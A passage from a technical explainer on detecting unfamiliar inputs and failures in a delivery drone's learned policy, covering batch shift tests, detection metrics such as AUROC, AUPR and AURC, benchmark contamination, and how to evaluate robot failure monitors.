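In the dust example, suppose successive scores have a correlation of 0.95, which fades geometrically over longer gaps. The 400 images, taken over 40 seconds of flight at ten a second, then carry about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the dust moves their mean by two-thirds of a standard error instead of four. If the engineers still assume independence, their false-alarm rate is about 39% instead of the intended 5%. A martingale can fail in the same way, since a gambler who has just seen several low p-values can expect another and profit by betting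 on it, even on a normal flight.

Shuffling images also spoils the classifier test. Nearly identical images from one flight end up in both the training and held-out sets, so the classifier can learn to recognise the flight and beat chance without any shift. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated data as an open problem. The engineers can reduce the problem by keeping each flight on one side of the split, shuffling whole flights in the MMD test, or using one average score per flight. They then need many flights instead of many images. A fleet of 50 drones making eight deliveries each could supply 400 flights in a day, but those flights would share that day's weather.

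A batch test also can't identify which inputs are unfamiliar, and a few dangerous ones may barely affect its result. With 100 images, the best method in *Failing Loudly* detected 64% of shifts when every image was altered, but only 25% when one in ten was. Batch tests are better suited to decisions made between flights, such as whether to clean a lens, ground the fleet or retrain the policy.

A batch test cannot stop the first wrong action, because the policy keeps controlling the drone while the test collects more inputs. Even the 14 very strange images in the betting example take 1.4 seconds to arrive, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 21 metres in that time.

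## How should detectors be tested, and what do benchmarks hide?

A detector can do well on a standard benchmark even if nearly all its alarms would be false in service. This is mainly because unfamiliar inputs make up a large share of most test sets but may be very rare on real flights.

Suppose the drone's detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar images, so only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are right. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *π* the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, then:

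$$P(\text{OOD} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Consider a detector that flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 95% of its alarms would be right. If only one image in 1,000 were unfamiliar, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%, with no loss of detection, for even half of its alarms to be right.

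### What each metric leaves out

If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC compares one unfamiliar input with one familiar input, so it doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. It also averages over thresholds that no operator would choose, since false-alarm rates above 10% take up nine-tenths of the ROC curve's horizontal axis.

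The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR, does depend on how rare OOD inputs are. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of OOD inputs caught, and AUPR is the average precision over all levels of recall. For the detector above, AUPR is about 0.99 on a balanced test set but 0.50 when one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Random scores have an AUPR equal to the share of OOD inputs in the test set, which makes results on different test sets hard to compare. The ImageNet test of *OpenOOD v1.5*, the benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, has 45,000 familiar images. One of its near OOD sets has 49,000 images and the other has 5,879, so random scores have an AUPR of 0.52 on the first and 0.12 on the second.

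FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, which researchers usually set using the test data. It can show differences that AUROC does not. On the mislabelled ImageNet photographs of *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the best AUROC among 21 detectors was within one percentage point of the best on an older test set, but FPR95 was about 65% on the mislabelled photographs and 48% on the older set.

### How a standard benchmark is built

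Zhang and colleagues reviewed the test settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. *OpenOOD v1.5* therefore fixes the data for four classification tasks. For CIFAR-10, the classifier trains on 50,000 photographs, and the detector has to separate 9,000 held-out photographs from images in six other datasets. Two of these datasets are near OOD (CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet) and four are far OOD (handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes). The researchers removed 1,203 images from the small ImageNet and 1,305 from the scenes because they overlapped with CIFAR's classes.

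*OpenOOD v1.5* also separates tuning from testing by supplying OOD images for tuning from classes that don't appear in the test. ODIN, the Mahalanobis score and several other detectors were originally tuned on the same kinds of OOD images used to test them. With separate tuning images, ODIN did worse than plain softmax on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.829 against 0.880 for near OOD and 0.880 against 0.907 for far OOD. The networks and datasets also differed from those in the original ODIN experiments, so the loss of favourable tuning may not be the only cause.

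Some older test sets are easy because of how their images were processed. Resized versions of the image collections LSUN and Tiny ImageNet contain obvious artefacts, so a detector can separate them from CIFAR-10 without responding to what the images show. *OpenOOD v1.5* leaves out these resized sets. Differences in photographic style can have a similar effect, as ViM's smaller lead on ImageNet-OOD suggests. ImageNet-O, by contrast, puts the softmax score at a disadvantage, because its designers chose images on which one particular network was confident.

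### Familiar objects in the OOD data

For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein looked through 400 random images from each of the OOD datasets commonly used with ImageNet. They counted an image as in-distribution if it showed an object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even in the background.

| Supposed OOD dataset | Images containing a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
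| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors affect whole classes. For example, the hayfield category in Places overlaps with the hay class in ImageNet. Others are accidental, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky.

Such errors limit how well any detector can score. If the known objects in Species receive the same scores as ordinary ImageNet photographs, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only about 0.72. The errors also penalise better networks. In a photograph of a flying fox, a strong network recognised the oranges in the background with high confidence, which counted as a missed detection. A weaker network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a success. Removing the known objects from Species lowered the share of wrongly accepted images by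 26 percentage points for softmax and 33 for the Mahalanobis score.

*OpenOOD v1.5* avoids some but not all of these datasets. Its near OOD results for ImageNet are averages over two datasets, one of which is a version of SSB-hard. By the same reasoning as for Species, a perfect detector would reach only about 0.79 on SSB-hard, so wrong labels may make near OOD detection look harder than it is.

The other near OOD dataset is NINCO, which Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built by checking every image. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they recommend reporting results for each class because an average hides wide variation. Their best detector accepted as in-distribution 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which look like ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a dataset of 3.1 million industrial images that is also meant to be free of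 such contamination.

They also tried images that any detector should reject, including plain black, white and grey ones. A detector failed a test if it accepted more than 10% of the images. ViM and the Mahalanobis score each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one network, ViM accepted every black, white and grey image. An engineer who relied on the NINCO average could therefore put a detector on the drone that gives no warning when something covers the lens.

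The opposite mistake is to leave a supposedly new class in the data used to fit the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* found such a leak and points out that checking the test images would not reveal it, so benchmark designers need to check both the fitting data and the test images.

### Rankings that change with the data

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared softmax, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, with the same network design and no tuning on OOD data. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs. With only 10% of the training data, it won on 3. They attribute the change to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few examples.

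Two toy datasets show why no ranking of detectors can hold everywhere. In the first, the unfamiliar points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier is very confident there, so softmax has an AUROC of 0, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the unfamiliar points lie close to the boundary, near a few stray training points. Softmax has an AUROC of 1 on this dataset, and the distance score has an AUROC of 0.325.

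The larger comparison in *OpenOOD v1.5* has similar reversals. Nearest neighbours had the best near-OOD result of any post hoc score on CIFAR-10, at 0.906. ASH scored only 0.753 there, although it beat nearest neighbours on ImageNet. ASH also did much worse with a transformer than with a convolutional network.

Changing the task can affect results even more. Zhang and colleagues applied three output scores to a network that estimates a person's age from a face photograph, and tested how well they detected images of textures and scenes. The best AUROC was 0.60 on textures and 0.64 on scenes. These results came from two different scores, and each did worse than chance on the other set of images. Most policies are more like this network than like an ImageNet classifier, because they output a quantity rather than an object label.

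### Measuring the errors that get through

All of these tests ask whether a detector recognises OOD inputs. Selective classification asks instead how many errors remain when the system rejects some inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. To draw a risk-coverage curve, sort the *N* test inputs from the most trusted to the least, and let *e_i* be 1 if the model is wrong on the *i*-th input and 0 otherwise. The risk after accepting the first *k* inputs, and the area under the curve (AURC), are:

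$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i, \qquad \text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

Lower values are better. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses this formula and also reports risk at fixed coverages, such as 80% and 90%. These risks are easier to relate to a particular use.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend AURC because it reflects both the model's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. An AUROC for separating errors from correct answers ignores accuracy, so a method that makes the network less accurate can score better if the extra errors are easy to spot. For example, ConfidNet had a better AUROC for errors than averaging the softmax over 50 randomly thinned copies of the network. But the averaging made the classifier more accurate and had a lower (better) AURC on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

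They then compared scores from several research communities on six image collections. The table shows AURC, as an average error rate, for a transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The third column gives results for new kinds of object within known classes, and the last for new classes taken from CIFAR-10.

| Score | Ordinary images | New subclasses | Corrupted images | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
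| Softmax | 1.4% | 7.0% | 6.9% | 23.8% |
| Maximum logit | 2.4% | 8.6% | 7.9% | 22.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 2.1% | 15.8% | 8.3% | 21.9% |

Softmax was best except on new classes, and the pattern was much the same elsewhere. No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of shifts. However, Jaeger and colleagues tested only a few OOD detection scores, and did not test energy, nearest neighbours or ViM. For the last column, they also left out familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so that the result would reflect the new classes.

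Many earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax because of rounding. A confident network's top probability can be so close to 1 that a computer stores it as exactly 1, so images with that score can no longer be ranked against each other. With the usual 32-bit numbers, this happened to 82% of CIFAR-10 images in the transformer. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949.

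### Corrections to AURC

AURC gives a lot of weight to a few confident errors. Suppose the drone makes ten decisions and one is wrong. If the wrong one ranks last in confidence, AURC is 0.01. Moving it up to ninth place adds 0.011, but moving it from second place to first adds 0.1, because the first accepted set then contains only that error. With many inputs, an error has a weight of −ln *u*, where *u* is the share of inputs ranked at least as high. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) also gives this form. The weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the top 1% mark.

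Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, divide the number of accepted errors by all *N* inputs instead of by the *k* accepted ones. In the example with ten decisions, each step up the ranking then adds the same amount, 0.01. The area under this new curve, AUGRC, has a simple relation to the accuracy *a* and the AUROC for errors:

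$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\, a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

A policy that is right 90% of the time with an error AUROC of 0.8 has an AUGRC of 0.023. A policy that is right 95% of the time with an error AUROC of 0.7 has an AUGRC of 0.016, so fewer errors get through on average even though its detector is weaker.

Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six datasets. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, AURC gave a better score to a method with both lower accuracy and a worse ranking, because of a few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabeled images.

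The older weighting can still be the right one for systems that accept only a small share of inputs, where confident errors matter most. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) studies such systems and therefore keeps a version of AURC. The two measures ranked its methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.91.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to test sets that mix familiar and OOD inputs, and to systems with two scores, such as one for novelty and one for uncertainty. At each level of coverage, the extended metric uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk on the test data. Adding a second score therefore can't worsen the result, which is a best case that an engineer choosing thresholds in advance may not reach.

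### What a test of an acting system needs

Risk-coverage curves assign no penalty to rejection and weight all errors equally, but for a drone, rejecting an output has consequences and some errors are worse than others. Dario and colleagues counted the errors their runway monitors caught and the correct outputs the monitors blocked. These counts are closer to what an operator needs.

Together, the three monitors caught errors on 9.7% of images and blocked correct outputs on 31.1%. Using all three is therefore worthwhile only if catching an error prevents more than 3.2 times as much harm as blocking a correct output causes. If the model-scope monitor is already in place, adding the other two is worthwhile only if that ratio is above 4.3. An operator could not get these figures from AUROC or AURC.

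The test inputs should also differ from the training data in ways that occur naturally. In Jaeger and colleagues' study, averaging over thinned copies of a transformer gave a slightly lower AURC than plain softmax on tissue slides from familiar hospitals. On slides from a new hospital, its AURC was 30%, compared with 6% for softmax. Test data also have to be independent of the training data. Dario and colleagues divided their training and validation images by runway, because pictures of the same runway are too similar. For the drone, keeping each flight within one set may not be enough, because different flights over one district show the same streets.

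Several recent robot studies fix the threshold in advance and measure detection delay. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets each threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs, which allows a false-alarm rate of 5% per run. Annotators mark when each failure begins, and the delay runs from that moment to the alarm, including computing time. But the study has only 20 other successful runs per task to check for false alarms, so even if none triggers an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

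The results in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) are just as uncertain, but they include intervals. On a real robot's stove task, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. Its AUROC was 0.84, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00. On a task with cups, the interval included chance, and the monitor caught all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first. The study also shows why delay should be measured separately. Two monitors had AUROCs too close to separate, but one typically raised the alarm 10 steps after the failure began and the other took 25.

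*ActProbe* (2026) reports the time to the first alarm at several target false-alarm rates, alongside the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. F1 depends on how often the policy fails in the test. A monitor that catches 90% of failures and flags 10% of successes has an F1 of 0.90 if half the runs fail, but 0.47 if one in 20 fails. Robot tests often contain many failures because researchers provoke them, so an F1 score from such a test would overstate the monitor's F1 on a reliable delivery drone.

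For reinforcement learning, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) reports false-alarm rates, delays and comparisons at matched times, but the faults it tests are artificial and it doesn't measure the harm they cause. YRC-Bench comes closer, because its reward reflects both the benefit of the expert's help and the penalty for using it. However, it assumes that a competent expert is always available, and a drone over a city may not have one.

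To measure the harm avoided, the engineers would have to fly the same policy with and without the monitor, with the fallback switched on, and compare crashes, forced landings and late parcels. If 5 flights in 1,000 end in a crash and the monitor prevents half of these crashes, they would need roughly 9,400 flights in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is hard to do with real aircraft, so they would have to do most of it in simulation, where the result depends on how well the simulator reproduces the conditions that cause real crashes.
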